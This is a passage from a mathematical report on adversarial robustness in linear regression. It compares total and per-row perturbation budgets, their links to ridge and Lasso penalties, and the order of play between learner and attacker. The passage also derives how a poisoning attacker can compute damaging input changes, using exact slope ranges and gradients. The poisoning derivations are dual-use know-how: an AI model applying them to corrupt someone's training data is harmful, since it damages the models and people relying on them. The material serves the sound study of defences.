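$$\text{total budget:}\quad \|r\|^2 + 2\delta\|w\|\,\sqrt{n}\,\|r\| + n\delta^2\|w\|^2,$$

$$\text{row limit:}\quad \|r\|^2 + 2\delta\|w\|\,\textstyle\sum_i |r_i| + n\delta^2\|w\|^2 .$$

Only the middle terms differ. The sum of the absolute residuals never exceeds $\sqrt{n}\,\|r\|$, and equals it only if all the residuals have the same absolute value. For a large sample of normally distributed residuals, the sum is about 80% of that maximum.

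The two-row example gives these slopes:

| Total budget ρ | Matching ridge penalty λ | Slope, total budget | Row limit δ = ρ/√2 | Slope, row limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 0.70 | 2.12 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 28.6 | 0.47 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 3.54 | 0.47 |

At $\delta = 3/\sqrt{2}$ the slope is 0.569, lower than the 0.7 for a total budget of 3, even though the row-limited attacker is weaker. Every perturbation it can make also fits within the total budget. But an attacker with a total budget uses most of it on the second row, where the residual is larger. The row limit forces the attacker to spread the change evenly, which makes the first row matter more to the learner. The model predicts too high a value for that row, and a lower slope corrects this.

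The last two rows of the table show another difference. Between $\delta \approx 2.54$ and $\delta \approx 3.74$ the slope stays at 0.467, the value at which the line passes through the first data point. A ridge slope keeps changing as $\lambda$ grows.

With one feature, every slope between 0 and 1 is a ridge slope for some $\lambda$ (0.569 corresponds to $\lambda = 18.9$). We need two features to show a fit that leaves the ridge path, the set of fits that ridge regression produces as $\lambda$ varies. Let $X$ be the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix and $y = (3, 1)$. Every ridge fit is then $y/(1+\lambda)$, so its coefficients are in the ratio 3 to 1. A row limit of 0.75 gives $w \approx (1.00, 0.48)$, a ratio of about 2.1 to 1, which no value of $\lambda$ reproduces.

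### When a worst case reduces to a penalty

Bertsimas and Copenhaver ask when the worst loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, for every residual and every $w$. This always holds for one kind of budget. Let $g$ be the norm that measures the residual and $h$ any norm of the coefficients, and allow the attacker every $\Delta$ that satisfies $g(\Delta w) \le \rho\,h(w)$ for all $w$. The worst loss is then $g(r) + \rho\,h(w)$, by the same triangle-inequality argument as for the Frobenius norm. Every penalty that is a norm therefore corresponds to some attacker, though not necessarily a realistic one.

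When the budget is stated in more familiar terms, the loss has to match it. Bertsimas and Copenhaver consider losses equal to the $\ell_p$ norm of the residual vector, which is the sum of absolute residuals for $p = 1$, the Euclidean length for $p = 2$ and the largest absolute residual for $p = \infty$.

| What the budget limits | Values of p for which the worst case is a loss plus a penalty |
|---|---|
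| The ℓq norm of all the entries of Δ (q = 2 is the Frobenius norm) | 1, q and ∞ |
| An ℓq norm of the singular values of Δ | 1, 2 and ∞ |
| The size of each row of Δ | 1 and ∞ |

When the attacker can change each row by at most $\delta$, the worst-case sum of absolute residuals is $\sum_i(|r_i| + \delta\|w\|) = \sum_i|r_i| + n\delta\|w\|$, which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the coefficients. The worst-case sum of squared residuals is $\sum_i(|r_i| + \delta\|w\|)^2$, which doesn't separate this way because expanding each square gives a term that multiplies $|r_i|$ by $\|w\|$.

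When the condition fails, the worst-case loss still lies between two penalised losses. If the attacker can change every entry of $X$ by up to $\rho$ and the loss is the length of the residual, the worst-case loss is between $\|r\| + \rho\sum_j|w_j|$ and $\|r\| + \sqrt{n}\,\rho\sum_j|w_j|$. With 10,000 rows, the two penalties differ by a factor of 100. Bertsimas and Copenhaver stress that the analyst can then no longer determine how large the penalty should be from the size of the attack.

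They also claim that the robust and penalised problems can have no solution in common. Their single-feature example does not establish this. They give the robust slope as 3/5 for every budget, but at a budget of 1 the correct value is 1/3, which the penalised problem also reaches. The two-feature example above supports part of the claim, since it has a robust fit that no ridge penalty can produce. However, the two paths still meet in that example, because for small budgets both include the exact fit $(3, 1)$.

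### Where the row-limited fit is close to ridge, and where it fits exactly

Even with its middle term, the row-limited loss can still give a ridge fit. Suppose the features balance across positive and negative residuals, so that $\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,x_i = 0$, where $x_i$ is row $i$ of $X$. The sum of absolute residuals is then $\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(r_i)\,y_i$, which small changes in $w$ do not affect. Apart from $\|r\|^2$, the loss now depends on $w$ only through its length, so the solution is a ridge fit.

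Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which this happens exactly: the responses are positive, every feature has mean zero in the sample, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response. For features distributed symmetrically around zero, it holds approximately in large samples. In data on 442 diabetes patients with ten features, they found that the coefficients under adversarial training closely followed those of ridge regression, except that the adversarial coefficients reached exactly zero at a finite $\delta$. When the limit applied to the largest change in any single input, the coefficient paths were almost indistinguishable from those of the Lasso. The two-row example meets neither condition on the features, because both its inputs are positive.

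Ridge and adversarial training part company when there are more features than rows. Many coefficient vectors then fit the data perfectly, and the shortest of them is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression approaches it as $\lambda$ falls to zero but never reaches it. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training selects it for every $\delta$ up to a threshold. For a Euclidean limit on each row, their threshold works out at

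$$\bar\delta = \frac{\|w_{\min}\|}{n\,\max_i |a_i|}, \qquad a = (XX^\top)^{-1}y,$$

where $w_{\min}$ is the minimum-norm interpolator. The result needs only linearly independent rows, so it covers the two-feature example, where the threshold is $\sqrt{10}/6 \approx 0.53$. The fit is $(3, 1)$ for every smaller $\delta$ and zero from $\delta \approx 0.79$, so all the shrinkage takes place between those two values.

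The reason is visible in a single row with $y = 1$ and an input vector of length 1. The best $w$ is some multiple $a$ of the input, and the worst residual is $|1-a| + \delta|a|$. The minimum is at $a = 1$ for every $\delta$ below 1 and at $a = 0$ for every $\delta$ above 1. Ribeiro and colleagues observed the corresponding abrupt change in simulations with 60 rows and 200 features, at the threshold that the theorem predicts.

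The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore already the robust choice against every row-limited attack up to $\bar\delta$. That robustness is less reassuring if the attacker has poisoned the rows, because the interpolator then fits the altered rows exactly. The protection also depends on the norm. If the learner minimises the Euclidean length of $w$ but an evasion attacker can change every input feature by a fixed amount, the bound on the extra error grows with the square root of the number of features. Even when the norms matched, the training radius with the lowest error under attack in the reported experiments was not always the radius of the attack.

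### Solving the row-limited problem with repeated ridge fits

The row-limited objective is convex, so general-purpose solvers can handle it, but they become slow when there are many features. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, turn it into a sequence of ridge regressions. Their method rests on the identity

$$(a+b)^2 = \min_{0<\eta<1} \; \frac{a^2}{\eta} + \frac{b^2}{1-\eta} \qquad (a, b > 0),$$

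with the minimum at $\eta = a/(a+b)$. Put $a = |r_i|$ and $b = \delta\|w\|$. For fixed values of $\eta$, the right-hand side is a weighted squared residual plus a multiple of $\|w\|^2$, which is a ridge problem. The algorithm alternates between solving that problem and updating the weights. For a Euclidean limit, the updates are

$$\text{weight of row } i = \frac{|r_i| + \delta\|w\|}{|r_i|}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{\delta}{\|w\|}\sum_i \big(|r_i| + \delta\|w\|\big).$$

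Rows with small residuals receive the largest weights, as in many outlier-resistant estimators. But no weight here falls below 1, even for a row with a huge residual. In the example with $\delta = 3/\sqrt{2}$, a starting slope of 0.7 is followed by 0.646, 0.616 and 0.598, and the sequence settles at 0.569. At that slope, the first row has a weight of 4.9, the second has 1.4, and the penalty is 21.0. Ordinary ridge weights all rows equally, so the row-limited fit can leave the ridge path when there are several features.

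In practice, the algorithm adds a very small constant to avoid dividing by zero when the model fits a row exactly. For large problems, it solves each ridge step only approximately, since the next step will change the weights. The tailored solver finished in under five minutes on the genomes of 504 wheat lines, while a general-purpose solver had not converged after a day.

### The distributional view

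The total budget and the row limit are the two ends of a single family. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, let the adversary replace the training sample, viewed as a probability distribution, by any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of it. This distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into the other. In the version of order $p$, moving a share $m$ of the data by a distance $t$ costs $m\,t^p$, and the distance is the $p$-th root of the total cost. Only the inputs may move. For $p$ between 2 and infinity, they prove that the worst average squared loss is

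$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|r_i| + t_i\|w\|\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p \le \delta^p ,$$

with $t_i \le \delta$ for every row when $p$ is infinite.

Each row has its own distance $t_i$, and $p$ controls how freely the adversary can concentrate the change in a few rows. At $p = 2$ the constraint is a total budget of $\rho = \sqrt{n}\,\delta$, which gives the ridge path again. At $p = \infty$ it is the row limit. The slopes of 0.7 and 0.569 in the example therefore come from the two ends of this family at the same $\delta = 3/\sqrt{2}$.

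When $p < 2$, the worst-case loss is infinite. Moving a share $m$ of the data by a large distance $t$ adds roughly $m\,t^2\|w\|^2$ to the loss but uses only $m\,t^p$ of the attacker's budget, so the attacker can increase the loss without limit by moving smaller shares of the data further. Neither ridge nor any other norm penalty protects against this attacker, who is very similar to one who can replace a few rows with arbitrary values.

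### Random perturbations instead of worst-case ones

Ridge regression in its usual squared form also has an exact interpretation that does not involve an attacker. Suppose the entries of $\Delta$ are independent random errors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared residual is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - (X+\Delta)w\|^2 = \|y - Xw\|^2 + n\sigma^2\|w\|^2 ,$$

which is the ridge objective with $\lambda = n\sigma^2$. Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook derives ridge regression in this way. The middle term of the two worst-case losses has vanished, because random changes are as likely to shorten a residual as to lengthen it. The penalty therefore depends on neither the residual nor the coefficients.

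To compare the two cases, let the random perturbation have an expected squared Frobenius norm of $\rho^2$. With one feature, this means $\lambda = \rho^2$. A budget of 3 then gives a penalty of 9 and a slope of 0.735, compared with 10.7 and 0.7 in the worst case. The relative difference is much larger for small perturbations, because the random penalty grows with the square of the budget and the worst-case penalty grows in proportion to it. At $\rho = 0.1$, the random penalty is 0.01 and the worst-case penalty is about 0.2. With $d$ features, the random penalty falls to $\rho^2/d$, because most random changes point in directions that hardly affect the predictions.

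Ridge also results if an adversary chooses the distribution of the errors but must keep their mean at zero for every row. The worst such errors all lie along $w$, so the penalty is $\rho^2$ regardless of the number of features. Stefansson and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Li and colleagues for this kind of link between ridge and distributional robustness. An attacker who knows the residuals has no reason to keep the mean at zero and can push each residual in the direction it already points, which makes the worst case worse than under the zero-mean constraint.

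### Setting the penalty from a budget

A learner who knows the total budget $\rho$ needs only ridge software. The learner can fit the model, use $\rho\|r\|/\|w\|$ as the next penalty, and repeat. In the example with $\rho = 3$, starting from least squares, the penalties are 6, 8.3, 9.4 and 10.0, approaching 10.7. Bisection on the secular equation is safer when the budget is close to the threshold at which the solution becomes zero.

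If the learner knows a limit $\delta$ on each row, ridge with $\rho = \sqrt{n}\,\delta$ gives a valid but somewhat pessimistic guarantee. Ridge can still be close to optimal. In the example, its slope of 0.7 has a worst residual of 4.46 against the row-limited attacker, compared with 4.40 for the optimal slope of 0.569.

The kind of budget matters more as the data grow. If the two rows are repeated a hundred times, a total budget of 3 gives a slope of 0.976, because the attacker must spread it over 200 rows. A limit of $3/\sqrt{2}$ on each row still gives 0.569. An analyst who assumes the wrong kind of budget therefore can't fix the error by collecting more data.

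Without a known budget, the learner can calibrate it to the noise in the responses. Suppose $y = Xw^\star + \varepsilon$, where $w^\star$ holds the true coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For an attacker who can change every input by up to $\delta$, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error that holds once

$$\delta > 3\,\frac{\|X^\top\varepsilon\|_\infty}{\|\varepsilon\|_1} ,$$

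where the numerator is the largest absolute entry of $X^\top\varepsilon$ and the denominator is the sum of the absolute noise values. Doubling the noise doubles both, so the required $\delta$ does not change. The corresponding condition for the Lasso has no such denominator, and its penalty has to grow with the noise.

Stefansson and colleagues extend the result to the whole family from $p = 2$ to infinity, and to other norms, which brings in the total budget and hence the ridge path. The identity $\lambda = \rho\|r\|/\|w\|$ shows how this works for ridge. Noisier responses lengthen the residual, which raises $\lambda$ with $\rho$ fixed. In their simulations with Gaussian noise, the error fell at the predicted rate for $p = 2, 3, 6$ and infinity. These simulations test the statistical theory and provide little evidence about which $p$ is best against an attacker.

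The 2025 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues uses this condition to set a default radius. The default is the 95th percentile of the ratio above, without the factor of 3, over many simulations of pure noise. A radius of this size usually gives zero coefficients when the responses are random. For the two-row example, the default is about 3.88, just beyond the 3.79 at which the row-limited slope becomes zero, which is a reasonable result with only two data points. On the wheat data, the model fitted with the default radius explained 35% of the variance in held-out cases, compared with 38% for a cross-validated Lasso, a difference well within the uncertainty of either figure.

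They also altered the test inputs of seven data sets by up to 0.2 per feature, which is an evasion attack. Adversarial training with the default radius had a higher $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) than the cross-validated Lasso on all seven, by margins ranging from 0.03 for diamond prices to 0.55 for abalone ages. The comparison does not show whether the form of the penalty or its strength made the difference, because cross-validation had chosen the Lasso's penalty for unaltered inputs.

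A default based on noise can also be far too small to protect against an attacker. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the required radius shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as rows accumulate, but the distance an attacker can move each row does not shrink.

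## Does it matter who moves first?

Robust least squares protects a learner who commits before the attacker moves. A poisoner acts before the learner fits anything, so the opposite order needs examining too. With the same payoff, the length of the residual on the perturbed data, and the same Frobenius budget, the two orders of play are

$$\underbrace{\max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \rho} \min_w \|y - (X+\Delta)w\|}_{\text{attacker leads}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_w \max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \rho} \|y - (X+\Delta)w\|}_{\text{learner leads}} .$$

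The inequality always holds because whoever moves second can adapt to the other's move. The order matters unless the two sides of the inequality are equal.

The standard minimax theorem guarantees equality when the payoff is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. The residual length is convex in $w$, but it is also convex in $\Delta$, so the theorem does not apply. In the two-row example with the slope fixed at 1, the perturbations $(1.8, 2.4)$ and $(-1.8, -2.4)$ each lengthen the residual from 2 to 3.61, but their average is zero and leaves it at 2. If the payoff were concave in $\Delta$, the residual under the average perturbation would be at least 3.61.

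### Why the order usually makes no difference

A direct argument gets around this. Let $w$ be the robust solution and $r = y - Xw$ its residual, and suppose that neither is zero. Setting the gradient of $\|y - Xw\| + \rho\|w\|$ to zero gives

$$X^\top r = \rho\,\|r\|\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} .$$

The attacker's best reply to $w$ is $\Delta^\star = -\rho\, r w^\top / (\|r\|\|w\|)$, which lengthens $r$ without turning it. Now let the learner see $X + \Delta^\star$ and refit. A least-squares residual has to be perpendicular to every column of the inputs, and the old $w$ already satisfies this:

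$$(X+\Delta^\star)^\top r = X^\top r - \rho\,\|r\|\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} = 0 .$$

The robust solution $w$ is therefore also the ordinary least-squares fit to the worst-case data. Neither player can gain by changing only their own choice, so $(w, \Delta^\star)$ is a saddle point. An attacker who moves first can guarantee at least the residual at this point by choosing $\Delta^\star$, and a learner who moves first can guarantee at most that residual by choosing $w$, so both orders give the same value.

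For $\rho = 3$ in the example, the robust slope was 0.7 and the attacker's reply was $\Delta^\star = (0.84, -2.88)$, which changes the inputs to $(3.84, 1.12)$. Their squared length is 16 and their product with $y$ is 11.2, so the least-squares slope is $11.2/16 = 0.7$. The squared residual is $29 - 11.2^2/16 = 21.16$, and its square root is 4.6, as before. An attacker who leads wants to turn the input vector as far away from $y$ as possible. The vector can turn no further than $(3.84, 1.12)$, where a line from the origin just touches the circle of radius 3 around $(3, 4)$.

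With more rows than features and a Frobenius budget, the order never matters, even in the cases left out so far. If the budget is so large that the robust solution is $w = 0$, an attacker who moves first can make the inputs perpendicular to $y$, so least squares also gives zero. If the robust fit is exact, the attacker still has a spare direction in which to push the residual. For example, with responses 3 and 4 instead of 1.4 and 5.2, the residual is 3 in either order.

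Simultaneous play therefore gives the same residual too. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, note that in zero-sum games a Nash equilibrium, where one exists, coincides with the Stackelberg equilibria. So the dispute over whether a learner should play Stackelberg or Nash matters little for this payoff.

### When the order does matter

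Suppose now that $X$ has at least as many features as rows, that its rows are linearly independent, and that its smallest singular value (the least factor by which $X^\top$ stretches any vector) is larger than $\rho$. No perturbation within the budget can then make the rows dependent, so if the attacker leads, the learner can fit the altered data exactly and the residual is zero. If the learner leads and $y$ is nonzero, the worst-case residual $\|y - Xw\| + \rho\|w\|$ is positive for every $w$. It is smallest at the minimum-norm interpolator $w_{\min}$, where it equals $\rho\|w_{\min}\|$.

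The first row of the example is enough to show this. With input 3, response 1.4 and $\rho = 1$, an attacker who leads can report any input between 2 and 4, and the learner divides 1.4 by it to get a slope that fits the reported point exactly. A learner who leads does best with a slope of 0.467, but the attacker then moves the input by 1, which causes a residual of 0.467.

A limit on each row can also make the order of play matter, though only slightly. The saddle-point argument still holds as long as no residual at the robust solution is exactly zero. With a limit of $\delta = 3$, however, the robust line passes through the first data point. The attacker is then indifferent between raising and lowering that input, and whichever it does, the learner would want to refit. The worst residual is 4.94 if the learner leads and 4.90 if the attacker leads.

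### Three games once the payoff is clean error

An exact fit to altered data has zero residual, but its coefficients may still be badly wrong. If the attacker's payoff is the clean error $H(w)$, the game is no longer zero-sum and the saddle-point argument fails. The question of who moves first can then refer to three different problems.

In one version of the game, the attacker moves first against a fixed fitting rule, such as least squares or ridge with a given $\lambda$. This is the bilevel problem from the start of the report, and it is hard to solve in general. In the example with $\rho = 1$, the most damaging perturbation raises the least-squares slope to 1.27 and the clean squared error from 4 to 5.77.

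In another version of the game, the learner moves first by fixing its coefficients. Taken literally, this order rules out poisoning, because coefficients published before the attack do not depend on the altered data. It makes sense for poisoning only in the form used earlier, where the learner minimizes its error on the worst clean matrix that the attacker could have altered into the observed one. The solution to this problem is robust least squares.

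In the last, the learner leads with a rule instead of coefficients. It might announce a value of $\lambda$, or a procedure for discarding badly fitting rows. The attacker responds to the rule, and then the learner runs it on the poisoned data. For ridge regression this gives

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \rho} \; H\big(w_\lambda(\Delta)\big), \qquad w_\lambda(\Delta) = \arg\min_w \|y - (X+\Delta)w\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2 ,$$

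which has three levels. This is the closest match to a company that runs a known training procedure on data from outside.

The example is small enough to work out the worst case over every perturbation of length up to 1:

| What the learner does | Slope under the worst attack | Clean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the poisoned data | 1.27 | 5.77 |
| Robust least squares with ρ = 1 on the poisoned data | 0.74 | 5.69 |
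| Ridge, with the best λ announced in advance (0.86) | 0.80 or 1.20 | 5.03 |
| Ridge, with λ chosen after the attack to minimise clean error | 0.82 | 4.83 |

Robust least squares is optimal when the learner commits to fixed coefficients, but it hardly improves on least squares when the learner commits to it as a rule that the attacker can anticipate. The attacker lengthens the inputs and turns them away from $y$, which lowers the slope, and the penalty lowers it further. A much weaker penalty does better because it balances the risk of a slope that is too high against the risk of one that is too low.

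The last two rows of the table use the clean data to find the best $\lambda$, but a real learner doesn't know which data are clean. A learner who did would fit only those. In practice the learner needs a substitute, such as a small trusted sample. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, a 2020 paper on classifiers, assumes a small clean set held out for choosing $\lambda$. It warns that tests can be misleading if they ignore how the attack changes the choice of $\lambda$. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) makes the same criticism of earlier attacks, which kept $\lambda$ constant whatever the attacker did. In the 2023 paper, the attacker leads and the learner chooses $\lambda$ again under attack, as in the table's last row. The learner does better choosing $\lambda$ after the attack, but ridge can only shrink coefficients, so it cannot correct an attack that makes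 the slope too small.

The result also depends on which estimation rules the learner may use. In Blanchet and colleagues' formulation of robust statistics, the statistician responds to the contamination by choosing a mapping from data to estimates, which is scored on uncontaminated data. If the permitted mappings included one that ignored the data and returned the true coefficients, contamination would do no harm.

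### Solving three levels

Choosing $\lambda$ is a bilevel problem even without an attacker, because the validation error depends on a model that solves the ridge problem. In *A Gradient Method for Multilevel Optimization*, Sato, Tanaka and Takeda (2021) add an attacker between the two levels. The learner sets $\lambda$, the attacker poisons the training data, and the learner then fits the model. They replace each lower problem with a fixed number of gradient-descent steps and differentiate through all of them. As the number of steps grows, the solutions approach those of the original problem. On noisy data, they report more stable predictions than when $\lambda$ is chosen without accounting for an attacker. The method takes considerable computation, since every step of the attacker's descent requires a full run of the learner's.

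Their convergence proof assumes that each lower-level problem has exactly one solution. The two-row example violates this assumption at the best $\lambda$, 0.86, where the attacker has two equally good attacks, one that raises the slope to 1.20 and one that lowers it to 0.80. The tie occurs there because the best $\lambda$ is the one that makes the two attacks equally harmful.

### What the order did in an experiment

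Lu and colleagues compared the two orders of play on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by adding poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. The accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell by 2.79 percentage points when the attacker moved first and by 2.56 when the learner did. For a convolutional network, accuracy fell by 1.11 and 0.47 points, respectively. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model is more robust if the learner moves first.

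That conclusion is doubtful. The test procedure trains the model from scratch on the poisoned data, so the learner being tested always moves last. The comparison seems to show that an attack is weaker when the attacker does not plan for this retraining. For logistic regression, the payoff made a larger difference than the order of moves. When the attacker maximised the learner's own training loss, accuracy fell by only 0.02 points, and for the convolutional network it rose. These are 2022 results for image classifiers, found by approximate algorithms, and they are weak evidence of the size of either effect in linear regression.

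### When the follower has several best responses

The two attacks at $\lambda = 0.86$ give the learner the same loss, so the attacker's choice between them does not matter. A tie matters when the leader prefers one of the follower's tied options, because the optimistic and pessimistic conventions then give different answers.

Both conventions are named from the leader's point of view, which is confusing when the leader is the attacker. Suppose the budget is 5 and the attacker reduces both inputs in the example to zero, so every slope fits the poisoned data equally well. An optimistic attacker expects the learner to choose an enormous slope, so the clean error has no upper limit. A pessimistic attacker expects a slope of 1 and a clean squared error of 4. Software that returns the shortest solution would give a slope of 0 and a clean squared error of 29.

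The attacker's payoff also jumps at this point. If the inputs shrink to a fraction $c$ of their true values, the least-squares slope is $1/c$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0 but drops to 0 at $c = 0$ under the shortest-solution rule. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) warn more generally that if the follower's problem is convex but not strongly convex, the leader's objective can take several values at one point or be discontinuous. A ridge penalty removes the jump. With $\lambda = 1$, the slope is $25c/(25c^2+1)$, which never exceeds 2.5 and returns smoothly to 0 as $c$ approaches 0.

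Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, choose between the optimistic and pessimistic conventions according to when the attack happens. In attacks on training data, the learner follows, and they think it may be reasonable to assume it has no antagonistic intent, which favours the optimistic convention. In attacks on a model already in use, the adversary follows and has no reason to help the learner, so they adopt the pessimistic convention.

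The second half of this is convincing, but the first half is weaker because a learner without hostile intent still has no reason to help the attacker. With more features than rows, least squares has infinitely many exact fits, and an optimistic attacker could assume the learner will choose one with arbitrarily large error on clean data. It makes more sense to model the tie-breaking rule that the learner's software uses.

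Many models avoid ties between the adversary's best responses. Brückner and Scheffer penalize the adversary quadratically for moving its data. Under their other assumptions, this leaves only one best response, so the two conventions give the same result. Benfield and colleagues drop those assumptions and report more accurate predictions on spam and fake reviews than with Brückner and Scheffer's method.

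### Can a follower be worse off with more features?

An extra feature cannot hurt a learner who leads, since the learner could commit to giving it a weight of zero. Handina and Mazumdar show that an extra feature can hurt a learner who follows. In their example, the true response is exactly $\beta^\top x$, with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. A population commits to shifting everyone's reported inputs by the same vector $e$ to raise the average prediction. The learner then fits a linear model without an intercept to the shifted inputs. The people in this population are data providers rather than attackers, and the learner's error is measured on the inputs they report.

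The learner's best coefficients are

$$w(e) = \Big(I - \frac{ee^\top}{1+\|e\|^2}\Big)\beta ,$$

and the average prediction is $e^\top\beta/(1+\|e\|^2)$. A larger shift raises the reported inputs but makes the learner trust them less. The best compromise for the population is a shift of length 1 in the direction of $\beta$, which costs the learner a mean squared error of $0.5\|\beta\|^2$.

If the learner adds the feature $\exp(-\|x\|^2)$, computed from the reported inputs, the larger model fits at least as well as the smaller one for any given shift. But the population anticipates the new model and changes its shift. With two inputs, its best shift has length about 3.4, and the learner's error rises to about $0.78\|\beta\|^2$. Handina and Mazumdar found this shift numerically, searching only along the direction of $\beta$.

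The example depends heavily on the missing intercept. A learner with an intercept could set it to $-\beta^\top e$, undo the shift and predict every response exactly, so the population would gain nothing. An extra feature can therefore help or hurt a follower, depending on whether it gives the other side a reason to manipulate less or more.

The learner can also do better by following. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) treats the order of play as a consequence of how often each side updates, and finds simple learning problems in which both sides do better when the people supplying the data lead. On this view, the learner can influence the order by changing how often it updates. A firm that refits its model every night while its data providers adapt over months is the follower, but it would become the leader if it kept the same model for a year.

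## How does an attacker who moves first find a damaging change?

For a learner who uses ridge regression with a fixed penalty $\lambda$, and an attacker who wants a large clean error, the bilevel problem is

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_F \le \rho} \; \|y - Xw\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w = \arg\min_v \; \|y - (X+\Delta)v\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2 .$$

Here the attacker measures the error on the clean training rows. Using a separate clean data set would change the objective but not the method.

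The ridge fit's optimality condition can replace the inner minimisation. With $\hat X = X + \Delta$, it is

$$(\hat X^\top \hat X + \lambda I)\,w = \hat X^\top y .$$

This leaves a single-level problem, which is still non-convex because the equation multiplies the attacker's unknowns by each other and by the learner's coefficients.

### One feature: an exact answer

With one feature and no penalty, the attacker replaces the input vector $x$ by some $z$ within distance $\rho$ of it, and the learner's slope becomes $z^\top y/\|z\|^2$. Assume $\rho < \|x\|$, so that the attacker cannot reduce the inputs to zero. The substitution $u = z/\|z\|^2$ makes the slope equal to $u^\top y$, which is linear in $u$. Dividing the constraint $\|z - x\|^2 \le \rho^2$ by $\|z\|^2$ and completing the square gives

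$$\left\| u - \frac{x}{\|x\|^2 - \rho^2} \right\| \le \frac{\rho}{\|x\|^2 - \rho^2} .$$

So $u$ also ranges over a ball. A linear function on a ball takes its extreme values at two opposite points, here in the directions $y$ and $-y$ from the centre. The attacker can therefore produce any slope in the range

$$\frac{x^\top y - \rho\|y\|}{\|x\|^2 - \rho^2} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{x^\top y + \rho\|y\|}{\|x\|^2 - \rho^2}$$

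and no slope outside it. In the two-row example, with inputs $(3, 4)$, responses $(1.4, 5.2)$ and a clean slope of 1, the ends of the range are:

| Budget ρ | Lowest slope | Clean squared error | Highest slope | Clean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.817 | 4.83 | 1.266 | 5.77 |
| 2 | 0.678 | 6.60 | 1.703 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 9.00 | 2.572 | 65.8 |
| 4 | 0.384 | 13.5 | 5.171 | 439 |

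The top of the range does more damage than the bottom at every budget. The midpoint of the range, $x^\top y/(\|x\|^2 - \rho^2)$, is larger than the clean slope $x^\top y/\|x\|^2$ when that slope is positive, so the top is further from the clean slope than the bottom is.

The attacker reaches a slope of 2.572 with a budget of 3 by changing the inputs from $(3, 4)$ to about $(0.98, 1.78)$. This shortens the input vector from 5 to 2.03, so the learner needs a much steeper line to fit the same responses. The perturbation that maximised the learner's residual at the same budget lowered the slope to 0.7 and left a clean squared error of only 6.25.

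The damaging attack also improves the apparent fit. The new input vector points along $x + \rho\,y/\|y\|$, which is closer to the direction of $y$ than $x$ was. After refitting, the residual has length 1.27 on the altered data, compared with 2 on the clean data. A learner who judges data by how well the line fits would therefore prefer the poisoned version.

As $\rho$ approaches $\|x\|$, the highest slope grows without limit. A ridge penalty prevents this, because $z^\top y/(\|z\|^2 + \lambda)$ cannot exceed $\|y\|/(2\sqrt\lambda)$. The penalty can also change whether the highest or lowest slope does more damage. With $\lambda = 5$ and a budget of 3, the slope can range from 0.49 to 1.20, and the lowest slope now gives the worst clean squared error, 10.6.

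### How the fit responds to one altered row

With several features there is no such formula, but the attacker can still use the implicit function theorem to work out how a small change to one row moves the coefficients. If an equation determines $w$ and the equation's derivative with respect to $w$ is invertible, then $w$ varies smoothly with the other quantities, and differentiating the equation gives the rate of change of $w$.

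Let $\hat x_i$ be row $i$ of the altered data, $r_i = y_i - \hat x_i^\top w$ its residual, and $K = \hat X^\top \hat X + \lambda I$. If row $i$ changes by a small vector $d\hat x_i$, the optimality condition continues to hold only if

$$K\,dw = \big(r_i I - \hat x_i w^\top\big)\,d\hat x_i .$$

Since $K$ is invertible, $dw$ is $K^{-1}$ times the right-hand side. Through the term with $r_i$, a badly fitted row pulls the coefficients in the direction in which its inputs move. The other term appears because the learner compensates, since a larger input needs smaller coefficients to give the same prediction. A small change $dy_i$ in the response has the simpler effect $dw = K^{-1}\hat x_i\,dy_i$.

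In the two-row example with no penalty, the second row has input 4 and residual 1.2, so the slope changes at a rate of $(1.2 - 4)/25 = -0.112$ per unit of input. Raising that input from 4 to 4.1 should lower the slope by 0.0112, and refitting confirms this. The first row has a rate of $-0.184$, so the attacker can move the slope more by changing that row's input by the same amount.

The chain rule turns this into a gradient of the clean error. Let $H(w) = \|y - Xw\|^2$ and $q = K^{-1}\nabla H(w)$. Then

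$$\nabla_{\hat x_i} H = r_i\,q - (\hat x_i^\top q)\,w , \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial y_i} = \hat x_i^\top q .$$

The vector $q$ is the same for every row, so the attacker can get the gradient for the whole data set by solving one linear system. Jagielski and colleagues give the matrix version with an intercept. Their printed formula has the product of the row and the coefficients in the wrong order for the formula's layout, which matters when implementing it with two or more features. They also note that the method is this simple only when the learning problem is convex. For a neural network, the attacker has to approximate the derivative numerically.

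### Following the gradient, and where it stops

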